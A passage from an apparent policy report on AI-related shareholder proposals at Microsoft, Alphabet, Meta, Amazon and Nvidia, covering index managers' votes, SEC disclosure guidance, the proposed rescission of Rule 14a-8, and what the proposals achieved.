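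Some investors accept Condon's argument anyway. Natasha Lamb co-founded Arjuna Capital, which filed the misinformation proposals at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. In *Can't We All Just Get Along* (2021), she wrote that investors and policymakers should take the argument seriously. Andrus and Simpson, of the California public pension fund CalPERS, described acting on climate change through investor coalitions and by urging regulators to make risk reporting mandatory. Mandatory reporting could also cover private companies such as OpenAI, which would answer part of Tallarita's first objection. But working through coalitions has become legally riskier for large managers since then.

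### Keeping the status of a passive investor

An investor with more than 5% of an American company's voting shares must disclose its stake. If it doesn't hold the shares to change or influence control of the company, it can use a short form called Schedule 13G and generally has until 45 days after the end of a quarter to report changes. Otherwise it must file the longer Schedule 13D within five business days of passing 5%, and report any material change within two business days. Losing the short form would be a serious burden for a manager that owns more than 5% of many companies and trades their shares daily.

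In February 2025 SEC staff narrowed access to the short form by updating their published interpretations of the disclosure rules. An investor may now tell executives its views and how they could affect its votes, but it may lose the short form if it "exerts pressure on management to implement specific measures or changes to a policy". One example is an investor that recommends specific action on a social or environmental policy and hints that it will vote against directors if the company refuses.

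BlackRock could therefore tell Microsoft that it wanted better reporting on the misuse of AI and might vote accordingly. If it threatened to vote against Sandra Peterson, the lead independent director, until Microsoft published such a report, it could lose the right to file the short form for its Microsoft shares. The staff's examples all concern pressure in talks with management, and none involves an investor that simply votes for an advisory proposal.

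The law firm Weil wrote that the guidance had an "immediate chilling effect" on talks between companies and their large shareholders. JD Supra's *Striking the Balance* (2025) found that most large institutions soon resumed some form of contact, but warned companies to expect less candour. Mayer Brown's *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs Aim to Clarify the Impact* (2026) reports that investors began sending agendas in advance and opening meetings with disclaimers about their purpose.

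SEC staff eased the position on 2 September 2026. They confirmed that an investor doesn't lose the short form merely by attending a meeting the company requested, explaining an earlier vote or asking about a company's disclosures. The investor may also discuss its views with people campaigning for votes.

The February 2025 guidance can't explain the ten votes on AI, because the managers had cast all of them by December 2024. It may have weakened their private requests to boards, which voting records don't show. A manager that opposes a proposal can still ask the board in private for part of what the filer wanted, but the guidance took away its strongest means of insisting.

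### Political and antitrust pressure

Political pressure began early enough to have affected the votes. In May 2021 the three managers backed some of the directors that the hedge fund Engine No. 1 had nominated at ExxonMobil against the company's wishes. Prentice and Kerber (2026) report in *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group* that Republican politicians, many from energy-producing states, have since attacked asset managers over their environmental and social positions and argued that these positions could break antitrust law.

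The managers retreated over the next three years. *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Vanguard left one climate alliance in 2022. BlackRock largely withdrew from another, Climate Action 100+, in early 2024, citing legal considerations, and State Street left at the same time. A Republican-led congressional committee reported that BlackRock and State Street had been wary of joining because of antitrust and reputational concerns.

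Some of this pressure fell on Arjuna, which also files AI proposals. The House Judiciary Committee's *Climate Control* accused Climate Action 100+ of colluding to reduce American companies' output and singled out Arjuna as a "radical member". House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2024) called the antitrust theories questionable and said the majority had almost no factual basis for them. A manager voting on an Arjuna proposal might still have noticed who filed it.

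In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the managers had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output and raise prices. A federal judge let most of the claims go ahead in August 2025. The states' theory would apply naturally to AI if one manager asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon to slow their development of models together. It would be a weak argument against voting for a report on training data, because such a report doesn't limit what any company produces.

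Politicians can reward managers as well as punish them. Texas officials once blacklisted BlackRock over its supposed hostility to fossil fuels. Bernd describes how the company has regained their favour while investing in data centres and gas power. Publicly backing proposals that criticise data centres could strain that relationship.

#### The position in late 2026

On 7 October 2026 the SEC published a report on the ExxonMobil vote. The SEC brought no charges, but warned that belonging to a group formed to change control of a particular company could count against an investor's use of Schedule 13G. An official told the Financial Times that those involved "came very close to not being passive". *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) describes the report as part of a broader campaign to curb investor activism on climate risks. The SEC doesn't enforce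 antitrust law, so its decision not to bring charges doesn't change the managers' antitrust exposure.

On 1 December the commission went further. In its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, the SEC confirmed that a manager and an index fund may agree that the manager will cast no votes, or will only abstain. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, explains another option, mirror voting, in which a manager splits a fund's votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders voted. According to Governance Intelligence, Hester Peirce, then an SEC commissioner, had said in June that the agency was considering mirror voting as an answer to the concentration of votes among passive managers.

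Mirror voting could help the filers of AI proposals. Suppose the three managers held a fifth of Microsoft and opposed every shareholder proposal in 2025. If they had instead mirrored other shareholders' votes, support for the proposal on data centres in high-risk countries would have risen from 27.5% to about 39%. Support for the proposal on AI training data would have risen from 13.4% to about 19%, enough to let shareholders resubmit it. But neither proposal would have passed, and filers would have had no chance of persuading the managers to support them.

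Political pressure fits the timing of BlackRock's retreat better than fees do. It also fits the gap between American and European managers, although European clients may simply want different votes. Northern Trust and Principal are also American and supported at least half of the AI proposals, but they are much smaller than BlackRock and attract less attention from politicians.

### Whether the proposals deserved support

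BlackRock said that companies already disclosed enough or that requests went too far. These reasons should be taken at face value before anyone looks for hidden ones. An investor could reasonably reject any one of the ten proposals. Even Norges Bank and Legal & General, which are both willing to oppose boards, disagreed on four of them.

The objection that a proposal is too prescriptive applies best to those seeking a new board committee at Amazon or a change to the audit committee's charter at Alphabet. Requests for reports can instead be too vague. A company asked about "improper" use of data can decide for itself what is improper and publish a long, reassuring report that tells investors very little. A manager who expects such a report loses nothing by voting against the proposal.

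Vanguard rejected all ten proposals, which is harder to explain by their wording. American managers in Morningstar Sustainalytics' sample supported an average of 30% of the AI proposals it covered. If a manager had a 30% chance of supporting each proposal independently, it would reject all ten only about 3% of the time. The proposals overlapped, so the true chance is higher, but Vanguard probably applied a stricter standard than most of its peers.

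One reason for index managers to apply a stricter standard is that their funds have less use for a report. A manager who picks stocks can read it and sell the shares, while an index fund benefits only if the report changes the company's conduct or helps the manager vote. That could be why Fidelity's stock pickers backed some AI proposals that Geode opposed on behalf of Fidelity's index funds. But index managers can still support such proposals, as Legal & General has.

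Managers also find some subjects easier to judge than others. Fisch observed that index funds support general governance rules, such as annual elections for all directors, and can defend them by their effect on the average company. A manager can apply such a rule to thousands of companies without studying each one. No comparable rule exists for training data, so a careful vote requires someone who understands the company's AI systems, and the way managers earn fees gives them little reason to hire that person. Leaving the question to the board costs less, even if the manager doesn't care about pleasing the board.

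Some savers want this deference. By July 2026, about 507,000 Vanguard investors with $151.3 billion had chosen a voting policy for their shares. Weighted by assets, 38% chose a policy that follows the board's recommendations and 28% chose Vanguard's own policy. These investors volunteered for the programme and chose one policy for all subjects, so their choices are weak evidence of savers' views on AI. But they weaken the argument that Vanguard is ignoring a general demand to oppose boards more often.

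### Evidence that would separate the explanations

BlackRock has a separate voting policy for funds with explicit climate goals. If those funds supported the proposals on AI data centres and climate targets while its other funds opposed them, BlackRock's staff didn't consider the wording unacceptable, and the difference would have to come from the policies' aims. The funds' annual voting disclosures should show how each fund voted.

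Researchers could test the influence of business ties by comparing a manager's votes at companies whose retirement plans it runs with its votes on similar proposals at other companies. To test the influence of political pressure, they would need to see how managers vote when it eases. If a court rejected the antitrust claims and the managers' support recovered, fear of the law would look like an important cause. If support stayed low, fees or doubts about the proposals would be more likely causes.

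Filers can test the managers' stated reasons. They could choose a company that has published nothing about when it would hold back a dangerous model, ask it to publish those conditions, and leave the details to its board. A manager that voted against this could hardly say that the company already discloses enough or that the proposal is too prescriptive. Such a proposal would also come closer to testing universal owner theory. None of the ten votes tested it, because no filer asked a company to give up profit to protect the wider economy.

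Internal records would be the most direct evidence, but managers rarely publish them. Lawsuits and congressional inquiries can make such records public, as when the House committee used documents from Arjuna. Messages between a manager's stewardship team and its lawyers before a vote on AI would reveal more about its motives than another year of voting results.

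## US rules on which proposals reach a ballot

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street don't file AI proposals, so they can vote only on those that other shareholders get onto a ballot. Since 1942, a federal rule has governed which shareholder proposals reach a ballot. The SEC proposed abolishing the rule in September 2026 and could make a final decision before next spring's annual meetings.

### How Rule 14a-8 worked until late 2025

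Under Rule 14a-8, a company must print a qualifying proposal unless it can show a reason not to. To qualify, a shareholder needs between $2,000 and $25,000 of shares, depending on how long it has held them. Until 2020, $2,000 held for one year was enough. The SEC proposed stricter requirements in 2019 and adopted the present ones the next year. Shareholders can't pool small holdings to reach the minimum. A saver whose only investment is an index fund can't file a proposal, because the fund owns the shares.

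Companies can exclude proposals on procedural grounds, such as arriving late or running over 500 words. Gensler (2022), in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Proposed Amendments to Rule 14a-8*, counted another 13 grounds that concern a proposal's substance. One covers repeat proposals with low past support, and another covers proposals the company has already substantially implemented. A company that publishes an annual report on responsible AI might cite substantial implementation to exclude a request for a report on training data. The filer would answer that the existing report does not measure whether the safeguards work. BlackRock usually gives a similar reason for voting against AI proposals, that the company already discloses enough, but in that case shareholders still get to vote on the proposal.

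A company that wanted to exclude a proposal normally asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, as Morgan Lewis' *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Announces Major Changes to Rule 14a-8* (2025) explains. The shareholder who filed the proposal could reply, and the staff then told both sides whether they agreed with the company. Their letter was informal and did not bind a court. But few companies wanted to exclude a proposal after the staff disagreed, so in practice the staff settled most disputes without the shareholder having to do more than write a reply.

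#### When AI is ordinary business

Companies may exclude a proposal about their ordinary business, meaning the everyday decisions that shareholders can't sensibly make at an annual meeting. The SEC has long made an exception for proposals on social issues important enough to go beyond such decisions. A company can still exclude one of these proposals if it micromanages the company, for example by prescribing methods or detailed timetables.

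Before Apple's 2024 annual meeting, the AFL-CIO asked the company to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple argued that choosing which technologies to use was ordinary business. That is true of most such choices, such as which model should sort photographs, because shareholders know no more about them than Apple's engineers do. The AFL-CIO based its case on the wider effects of AI, including discrimination in hiring and the loss of jobs, and left the choice of technology to Apple. In January 2024 the SEC's staff agreed with the AFL-CIO that the proposal's subject went beyond ordinary business and that it did not seek to micromanage the company. The proposal received more than a third of the votes at the meeting.

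In February 2025, SEC staff stopped asking whether an issue mattered to society at large and began asking whether it mattered to the particular company. A clothing retailer that uses AI to forecast sales could benefit a good deal. Microsoft or Alphabet would find it harder to argue that AI is insignificant to its business, so it would more likely argue that a proposal micromanages the company or that its existing reports already cover the request.

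### The SEC's staff stop answering

SEC chairman Paul Atkins signalled a larger change in a speech on 9 October 2025. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calls this a potential departure from the SEC's longstanding approach to proposals that only request action. Atkins expressed "high confidence" that staff would let a company exclude such a proposal if its lawyers gave an opinion that Delaware law did not allow the proposal. SHARE, the Canadian group behind the proposal on AI oversight at Alphabet, reports that Atkins also accused filers of politicising the ballot.

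If requests to the board are improper, as Atkins's theory holds, shareholders could propose hardly anything except changes to the company's own bylaws, because orders to the board can already break state law. By contrast, the text of Rule 14a-8 had for decades provided that staff would presume a request to be proper unless the company showed otherwise.

On 17 November 2025 the SEC staff announced that they would stop answering most exclusion requests for the season running to 30 September 2026. *Shareholder Proposals* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, quotes their reasons, which included the backlog after the government shutdown and the extensive guidance already available. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Issues Statement Revising Its Role in the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2025), they would still answer requests that relied on state law, the ground Atkins had raised in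 the speech.

If a company declared without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, the staff would still send a letter of no objection based solely on that declaration (McGuireWoods). The letters Amazon received for its 2026 exclusions were of this kind and gave filers no ruling to contest.

Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals for the 2026 season, down 17% from 951 the year before. The staff's decision probably discouraged some filers, since there is less reason to prepare a proposal when the company can exclude it without staff review. But support for environmental and social proposals had been falling for years, which was also a reason to file fewer of them, and the totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

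The SEC staff withdrew completely from the shareholder proposal process on 14 August 2026, this time with no end date. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Withdraws Indefinitely from the Shareholder Proposal Process* points out that companies must still notify the SEC when they exclude a proposal. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, advises companies that the risks of exclusion are much the same for 2027 as for 2026. That makes sense, because a letter that repeated a company's own declaration had protected it very little. Companies that exclude proposals still face possible lawsuits and protest votes against their directors.

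#### Going to court instead

*Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* (2026), also on the Harvard forum, reports a significant increase in federal lawsuits during the 2026 season by filers trying to stop companies from excluding their proposals. A judge can order a company to print a proposal, which the staff never could. But a lawsuit costs far more than a letter, and the filer must either win before the company prints its proxy statement or persuade the judge to act urgently. A large pension fund can afford to sue more easily than an individual with $2,000 of shares.

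An older case against Walmart suggests how courts might treat AI products. In 2014 a federal judge ordered the company to print a church's proposal on how its board oversaw the sale of products such as rifles with high-capacity magazines. An appeals court reversed the order in 2015 because it considered a shop's choice of products to be ordinary business. Federal courts in Delaware must follow that decision. The decision would help Amazon against a proposal about which AI services it should sell. It would help less against a request to report whether Amazon follows its own AI policies, because that request leaves the choice of services to the company.

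Companies can also sue to keep a proposal off the ballot. In January 2024 ExxonMobil bypassed the SEC staff and sued Arjuna Capital over a proposal for faster emissions cuts. Arjuna withdrew the proposal, but Exxon pursued the case until Arjuna promised not to file a similar proposal again. The case may make small investment firms hesitate to file proposals at companies with large legal budgets.

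### The proposal to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 (Release 34-106383). State law would then determine whether a company has to print a shareholder's proposal. The company's governing documents could determine this instead where state law allows.

Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC regulate how companies and others ask shareholders for their votes. Atkins (2026) argues in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8* that this power does not extend to deciding which matters are proper subjects for a vote, because corporate law belongs to the states and Congress has not authorised the SEC to override them on this point.

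A federal court has described the power more broadly. In *Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility v. SEC*, a case about the stricter 2020 requirements, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that Congress had authorised rules to curb growing abuses of the proxy process, and quoted the SEC's earlier statement that regulating this process was one of its original responsibilities. This is awkward for the SEC but hardly decisive, because the passage is about proxy regulation in general, and nobody disputes that the SEC can require honest proxy statements. The dispute is over whether a shareholder's right to raise a question at the meeting means much if absent shareholders can't vote on it through the company's proxy card.

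The SEC also gives policy reasons in its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). It says that experience has not borne out many of the rule's original justifications, and that the rule has drawn it into judging questions of state law and kept states from developing their own rules. Atkins hopes that states competing to attract companies will now write their own frameworks. If the SEC is right about its authority, it has no power to keep even a more limited rule, so it can't compromise by raising the ownership requirement or narrowing the permitted subjects.

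#### Votes on proposals missing from the card

A shareholder can already raise a proposal outside Rule 14a-8 and ask others to support it on a separate proxy card. If the shareholder gives the company timely notice and solicits enough other shareholders, management can't use the votes entrusted to it to defeat the proposal. The SEC wants to remove that protection.

WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) lists three conditions that management would have to meet instead. The proxy statement would briefly describe the proposal and how management intends to vote. The proxy card would refer to that description and include a box for shareholders who don't want management to vote their shares on the proposal. A single box could cover any number of proposals, and management could vote the shares of anyone who left it blank.

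Ticking the box would stop management from voting the shares, but it would not count as a vote in favour. Take the human rights due diligence proposal at Microsoft in 2025, which won 1,337 million votes, or about 26%. Suppose Microsoft had omitted it, and only half of its supporters had used the filers' separate card:

| What the other half did with Microsoft's card | Certified support |
|---|---|
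| Left the box blank, so management voted their shares against | 13% |
| Ticked the box, so nobody voted their shares on the proposal | 15% |

The example assumes that every other vote stayed the same. Large index managers have staff who could handle a second card, but a small fund that votes at thousands of companies might not bother. Under this arrangement, a low result would be weaker evidence of what investors think. In its full release, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the SEC discusses reversing the default or requiring a separate box for each proposal. Either alternative would make the count a better guide to shareholders' views.

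#### Costs, benefits and free speech

*Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) reports an SEC estimate that abolishing the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie, an investor advocate who opposes the plan, complains that the SEC put no dollar value on any of the rule's benefits. At that average, the six shareholder proposals on Microsoft's 2025 ballot would have cost the company just under $300,000, which is trivial for Microsoft but would matter to a small listed company.

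McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who associate the passage of a governance proposal with a 1.3% rise in the company's share price beyond what the market would explain. At a company worth $10 billion, that is $130 million, more than the SEC expects the whole market to save in three years. This finding is a strong reply to an estimate that counts only costs, but it is weaker support for AI proposals, which ask for reports and have not passed at any of the five companies. Any benefit from AI proposals would have to come from what companies do in response to a failed vote or to avoid a vote.

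Investor groups were lobbying before the SEC published its plan. Mahoney (2026) wrote *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* to Atkins on behalf of the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members manage about $5 trillion. In *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, investor advocates called the rule a "cornerstone" of corporate governance and suggested narrower changes. On 18 November, Ceres, a group that works with investors on environmental risks, urged the SEC to withdraw the plan because the rule is shareholders' main way to put written requests on a company's ballot.

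Three years earlier, the National Association of Manufacturers had argued in its brief in *NCPPR v. SEC* (2023) that the rule breached the First Amendment by forcing companies to publish shareholders' opinions at the companies' expense. It also argued that the SEC lacked the statutory authority to require this, which is now the SEC's own position. The speech argument has some force when a company has to print a view it finds offensive, but readers are unlikely to mistake the proposal for the company's opinion, because the proxy statement labels it as a shareholder's and the board can answer it on the same page.

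Comments closed on 20 November 2026, and the SEC had not voted on a final rule by early December. McRitchie wants proposals that shareholders have already submitted to stay under the current rule. This matters for the 2027 season because Alphabet's and Meta's deadlines for submitting proposals fall in late December, while their proxy statements usually appear in April. A new federal rule can normally take effect 30 days after publication, or 60 if it is major. If the SEC voted in January without protecting pending proposals, companies might be free to leave them out of their proxy statements.

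Congress could overturn the decision, as McRitchie suggests, but President Trump would probably veto that. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that, according to the investor advocates' petition, asked the SEC to consider curtailing environmental and social proposals. A lawsuit seems a more likely obstacle. McRitchie notes that even some supporters of abolition have called for a federal statute on shareholder proposals. Such a statute would answer the objection about the SEC's authority without leaving everything to the states.

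### Microsoft's promise

The National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind the training data proposals, has been asking companies to keep shareholders' proposal rights whatever the SEC decides. Holloway reported that Microsoft agreed to preserve them through 2027, and the group has made a similar filing at Oracle. Its campaign shows that the dispute over Rule 14a-8 doesn't follow party lines, because conservative filers would also lose access to the ballot under a plan that a Republican-led SEC has put forward partly in response to complaints about progressive filers.

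If the promise covers Microsoft's December 2027 meeting, shareholders will be able to put proposals on at least one more ballot there even if the SEC abolishes the rule this winter. But if Microsoft keeps the existing rule's grounds for exclusion along with the right to file, it could still refuse the group's best-known proposal, on training data, because that proposal won too little support in 2025 to return before late 2028. Someone would also have to settle any dispute over the promise, and the SEC's staff no longer fill that role.

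### What state law would leave open

Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and the other four companies have long been incorporated in Delaware. In both states, shareholders can raise proper business at the annual meeting if they follow the company's advance notice requirements. But the SEC acknowledges in its fact sheet that existing state law doesn't require a company to include proposals filed outside Rule 14a-8 on its own proxy card.

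A filer without access to the company's proxy card would have to contact shareholders itself or rely on the votes of those who attend the meeting. United for Respect's proposal for a worker council at Amazon won 0.001% of the vote when it was raised from the floor in 2026. A filer with money could win far more votes by sending shareholders its own cards, but that could cost far more than the $49,000 that companies are supposed to save.

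Shareholders in both states can also change the bylaws, which offers a way to replace the federal rule. A bylaw could require the company to print proposals from anyone who has held a certain number of shares for a certain time. The prospects differ according to who controls the votes:

| Company | State | Prospects for a bylaw that protects proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Washington | No controlling shareholder; the company has promised to preserve proposal rights through 2027 |
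| Amazon | Delaware | Could pass without Jeff Bezos's votes |
| Nvidia | Delaware | No controlling shareholder, but some decisions need more than a simple majority |
| Alphabet | Delaware | Larry Page and Sergey Brin can defeat it together |
| Meta | Delaware | Mark Zuckerberg can defeat it alone |

At Microsoft and Amazon, the large index managers' votes could decide whether such a bylaw passed. BlackRock might be more willing to support it than a proposal about AI, because BlackRock has backed governance proposals that protect minority shareholders. But boards can usually amend bylaws too, so the filer would need to stop the directors from repealing the new one.

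In a 2008 case involving the software company CA, Delaware's supreme court considered a bylaw that would have made the company reimburse shareholders for certain campaigns to elect directors. The court held that shareholders could vote on the subject but that this version was invalid, because it could force directors to pay when their duties to the company required them to refuse. Delaware then changed its law to permit bylaws on reimbursement and on listing shareholders' candidates on the company's ballot, but those provisions cover board elections, not requests for reports on AI. A bylaw that forced directors to put every shareholder proposal on the ballot might therefore need an exception for cases in which doing so would breach their duties, and a reluctant board could try to apply that exception too broadly.

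Competition between states may produce rules like the one Texas has let listed companies adopt since 2025. Under that rule, a shareholder who submits a proposal must have held $1 million of shares, or 3% of the company, for six months and must solicit holders of at least two-thirds of the votes. The 56 filers of the latest due diligence proposal at Microsoft own more than $5 million of shares each on average, so many could meet the ownership threshold, but they would also have to pay to solicit other shareholders. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, and Alphabet or Meta could reincorporate there with their founders' votes.

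While Rule 14a-8 exists, filers could still use it to propose a bylaw that protects the right to file. But each filer may submit only one proposal, so a group that proposed such a bylaw would have to give up its AI proposal at that company for the year.

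## What the proposals asked for and what companies did afterwards

Shareholders at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have voted on more than thirty AI-related proposals since 2023 and passed none. The companies have still done some of what the filers wanted. In a few cases they did so because of shareholders, but in others the company had a different reason or had already decided before the vote.

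### The proposals by subject

Most filers wanted a report. The subjects varied, and so did the support:

| Subject | What the filers wanted to know | Examples of certified support |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the company uses other people's data improperly | 36.2% (Microsoft 2024), 9.9% (Meta 2025) |
| Misinformation | How the company limits false content made with AI | 21% (Microsoft 2023), 9.3% (Alphabet 2026) |
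| Human rights | Whether governments and other customers misuse its technology | 27.5% (Microsoft 2025), 6.0% (Alphabet 2026) |
| Energy and water | How it will meet its environmental goals as data centres grow | 20.1% (Amazon 2025), 1.5% (Alphabet 2026) |
| Board oversight | Which directors are responsible for AI | 10.3% (Amazon 2025), 3.7% (Alphabet 2026) |
| Political or religious bias | Whether its AI censors some views | 0.69% (Microsoft 2025) |
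| Jobs | How AI affects workers | 0.001% (Amazon 2026, raised from the floor) |
| Returns on spending | What its AI investments earn | No vote yet |

The highest figure, for training data at Microsoft, comes from PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*.

Certified support depends on who owns the company as well as on the proposal's subject. Excluding founders' votes, the 2026 proposals on data centres and climate goals won 21% to 23% support at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Support for the training data proposals varied much more, from 13% at Microsoft in 2025 to as much as 38% at Alphabet six months later. Investors could judge the climate proposals against the companies' own targets, while support for the training data proposals may depend more on what proxy advisers recommend.

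Filers with opposing politics have used almost the same text. In 2024 Arjuna Capital asked Meta for a yearly report on the risks of AI misinformation to its "operations and finances, and to public welfare" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The conservative National Legal and Policy Center used the same phrase in its requests about training data. A filer could use this wording to ask about almost any harm, including the loss of control over a powerful model.

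### No known proposal on catastrophic risk

No shareholder is known to have filed a proposal at the five companies that mentions catastrophic misuse of AI, loss of control or superintelligence. None seems to have asked about a frontier safety policy, a developer's written plan for what it will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025) lists thirteen subjects of AI-related proposals, and the closest to any of these dangers is weapons development. The 2026 reviews by Glass Lewis and Westcott and the press coverage of these meetings mention no proposal on these dangers or on frontier safety policies. These sources mostly cover proposals that reached a ballot, so they could have missed one that a filer withdrew.

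The campaigns use the vocabulary of AI safety, but with other meanings. Open MIC's *'Existential Risks'* is about misinformation proposals at Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet shareholders warned of an "existential threat" in their 2026 proposal on the same subject, but Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* shows that they meant a threat to generative AI technology itself. Campaign material on ICCR's website quotes a reviewer who thought a tool built into YouTube Shorts could create "disinformation on a catastrophic scale".

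Amazon kept IPJC's proposal on responsible AI, *Alignment Report* (2026), off its 2026 ballot. By "alignment", the filers meant whether Amazon's sales matched its own responsible AI policy, while AI researchers use the word for whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. One of the policy's eight priorities, safety, includes preventing harmful output and misuse, so a thorough answer from Amazon could have touched on dangerous capabilities, although the filers' examples were government contracts.

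Filers have a practical reason to leave catastrophic risk out of their proposals. They have only 500 words to persuade investors, and on privacy or misinformation they can cite fines, lawsuits and news reports. A financial case is harder to make about a disaster that has not happened. But the Amazon proposal suggests a way around this. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all published frontier safety policies by early 2025, and a shareholder could ask any of them to report each time it departed from its own policy.

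### Why average support fell

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, by Glass Lewis's count. Investors' views had little to do with the second fall. Five requests came to a vote in both 2025 and 2026, and their average hardly moved:

| Proposal | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: training data | 12.4% | 12.3% |
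| Meta: training data | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Amazon: climate goals and data centres | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Alphabet: climate goals and data centres | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Meta: climate goals and data centres | About 3.2% | 6.9% |
| Average | 10.8% | 11.0% |

Meta's climate figure for 2025 is inferred from Westcott's average of 10.5% for the three companies' climate proposals that year. Without Meta's climate proposal, the average of the other four dropped from 12.7% to 12.1%, still a much smaller fall than Glass Lewis's.

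The rest of the decline came from the other proposals on the 2026 ballots. Ten proposals from that year average 7.6%, so they are probably the ten that Glass Lewis counted. The five in the table averaged 11.0%, and the other five only 4.2%. One of those other five was the worker council proposal at Amazon, which most investors never saw on their voting forms. Without it, the overall average would have been 8.5%, so it accounts for about two-fifths of the fall between 2025 and 2026. Minerva Analytics' *Amazon Shareholder Proposals* describes the same distortion in 2022, when five of Amazon's fifteen proposals won at least 40% but two with less than 1% pulled the average down.

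The first fall, from 21.4% to 9.8%, is harder to explain. It coincided with ISS's retreat from environmental and social proposals. Investors in general had also been supporting these proposals less for years. Yet Mishra found that, outside a small group of environmental proposals, support for AI proposals at American companies had fallen less sharply than support for environmental and social proposals as a whole.

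Mishra covers more companies and counts proposals differently, and an average of a few votes at three companies can change a lot depending on which proposals are included. The 2024 average of 21.4% looks high beside the individual results. The human rights proposal at Amazon won 16.8% that year, and the misinformation proposal at Meta won an estimated 54% of outside votes, which would be about 17% of all votes at 2026 turnout. Other proposals must have done much better than 21.4% to bring the average up to that level, which at Alphabet or Meta would have taken more than two-thirds of the outside votes. Investors probably did become less willing to support AI proposals in 2025, but the averages may exaggerate the change.

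#### Compared with the wider market

Westcott reports that average support for environmental and social proposals levelled off at 10% in 2026, or 15.2% excluding proposals from conservative groups. ISS backed 13% of the proposals, up slightly from the year before, and filers made fewer and milder requests. Cooley reports that average support at technology companies was 13% for environmental proposals and also 13% for social proposals, and counts proposals from opponents of such causes separately.

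The AI proposals' 7.6% average is lower than the market-wide averages, but most of those votes took place at Alphabet and Meta, where founders have voting control. Without the founders' votes, the same ten proposals averaged between 18% and 20%, depending on how many of Alphabet's Class B shares are excluded. This comparison slightly overstates the AI proposals' relative support, because some companies in the market-wide averages also have controlling founders. Even so, outside investors don't seem to dislike the AI proposals more than other social and environmental requests.

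### Apple, Disney and other companies

The AFL-CIO's 2024 request for Apple to report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shareholders push for big tech to report on human rights risks*. Less than three months earlier, the misinformation proposal at Microsoft had won 21%. Neither company has a controlling founder, so the difference reflects investors' views. Apple had said much less publicly about its AI than Microsoft had, which made it harder to object that Apple already disclosed enough. The AFL-CIO's request was also simple.

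The same federation withdrew proposals at Disney and Comcast after both agreed to disclose more about their use of AI. These are the clearest commitments on AI that a filer is known to have won, and neither company is a frontier developer. Actors and writers had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI, so the studios already had to explain their plans to their workforce. They could also describe how they used AI without revealing much about a product they sold, whereas a detailed report on a frontier developer's models could help its competitors.

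Support for proposals on the same subject can also vary widely between companies. NorthStar Asset Management asked Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centres, to report on its water risks. Support rose from 10.4% in 2025 to 22.5% in 2026, while the water proposal at Alphabet won less than 5% of outside votes. NorthStar had stressed drought-prone areas, and water matters more to a company whose whole business is data centres.

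At the data analysis company Palantir, 56% of investors other than insiders voted for a human rights assessment, according to a co-filer quoted by Investor Advocates for Social Justice. That is more than twice the support for either human rights proposal at Microsoft in 2025. Palantir is best known for its work for armies, police and immigration authorities, so its investors had good reason to treat misuse by governments as a major issue.

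### What companies changed

Microsoft published its first transparency report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after 21% of the votes had gone to the misinformation proposal. In July 2023, before the vote, the company had already promised an annual report as part of its voluntary commitments to the White House. The vote therefore can't explain why Microsoft decided to publish a report, though it may have affected what went into it.

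Alphabet's risk committee can more plausibly be credited to shareholders, though not to those who voted on AI. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) traces the committee to a derivative lawsuit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. The shareholders who sued accused the board of allowing systematic anticompetitive behaviour. To settle the case, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years and to reorganise how it oversees compliance, a much larger commitment than any AI proposal at the company has produced.

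Meta has put generative AI in a committee's charter, and SHARE cites a version dated 30 May 2024, the day after Meta's shareholders voted on two AI proposals. The timing is weak evidence that the votes influenced the charter, because boards often approve new charters around the annual meeting and must draft them beforehand. The two proposals also concerned misinformation and advertising, not committees.

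Many boards have made similar changes without any vote. SHARE cites a Glass Lewis survey in which 63% of S&P 100 companies had assigned AI oversight to a committee. Few of those companies had faced a proposal about it, so regulation, legal advice and imitation of other boards must account for most of the trend. Almost half the American investors in the survey wanted companies to write AI oversight into a charter or similar document, yet only about 11.5% of Alphabet's outside votes went to a proposal for that. The survey counts each investor once, while a vote counts shares, so opposition from a few very large investors can explain the gap. Some investors may also support the general idea but not this proposal.

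#### Answers from the board

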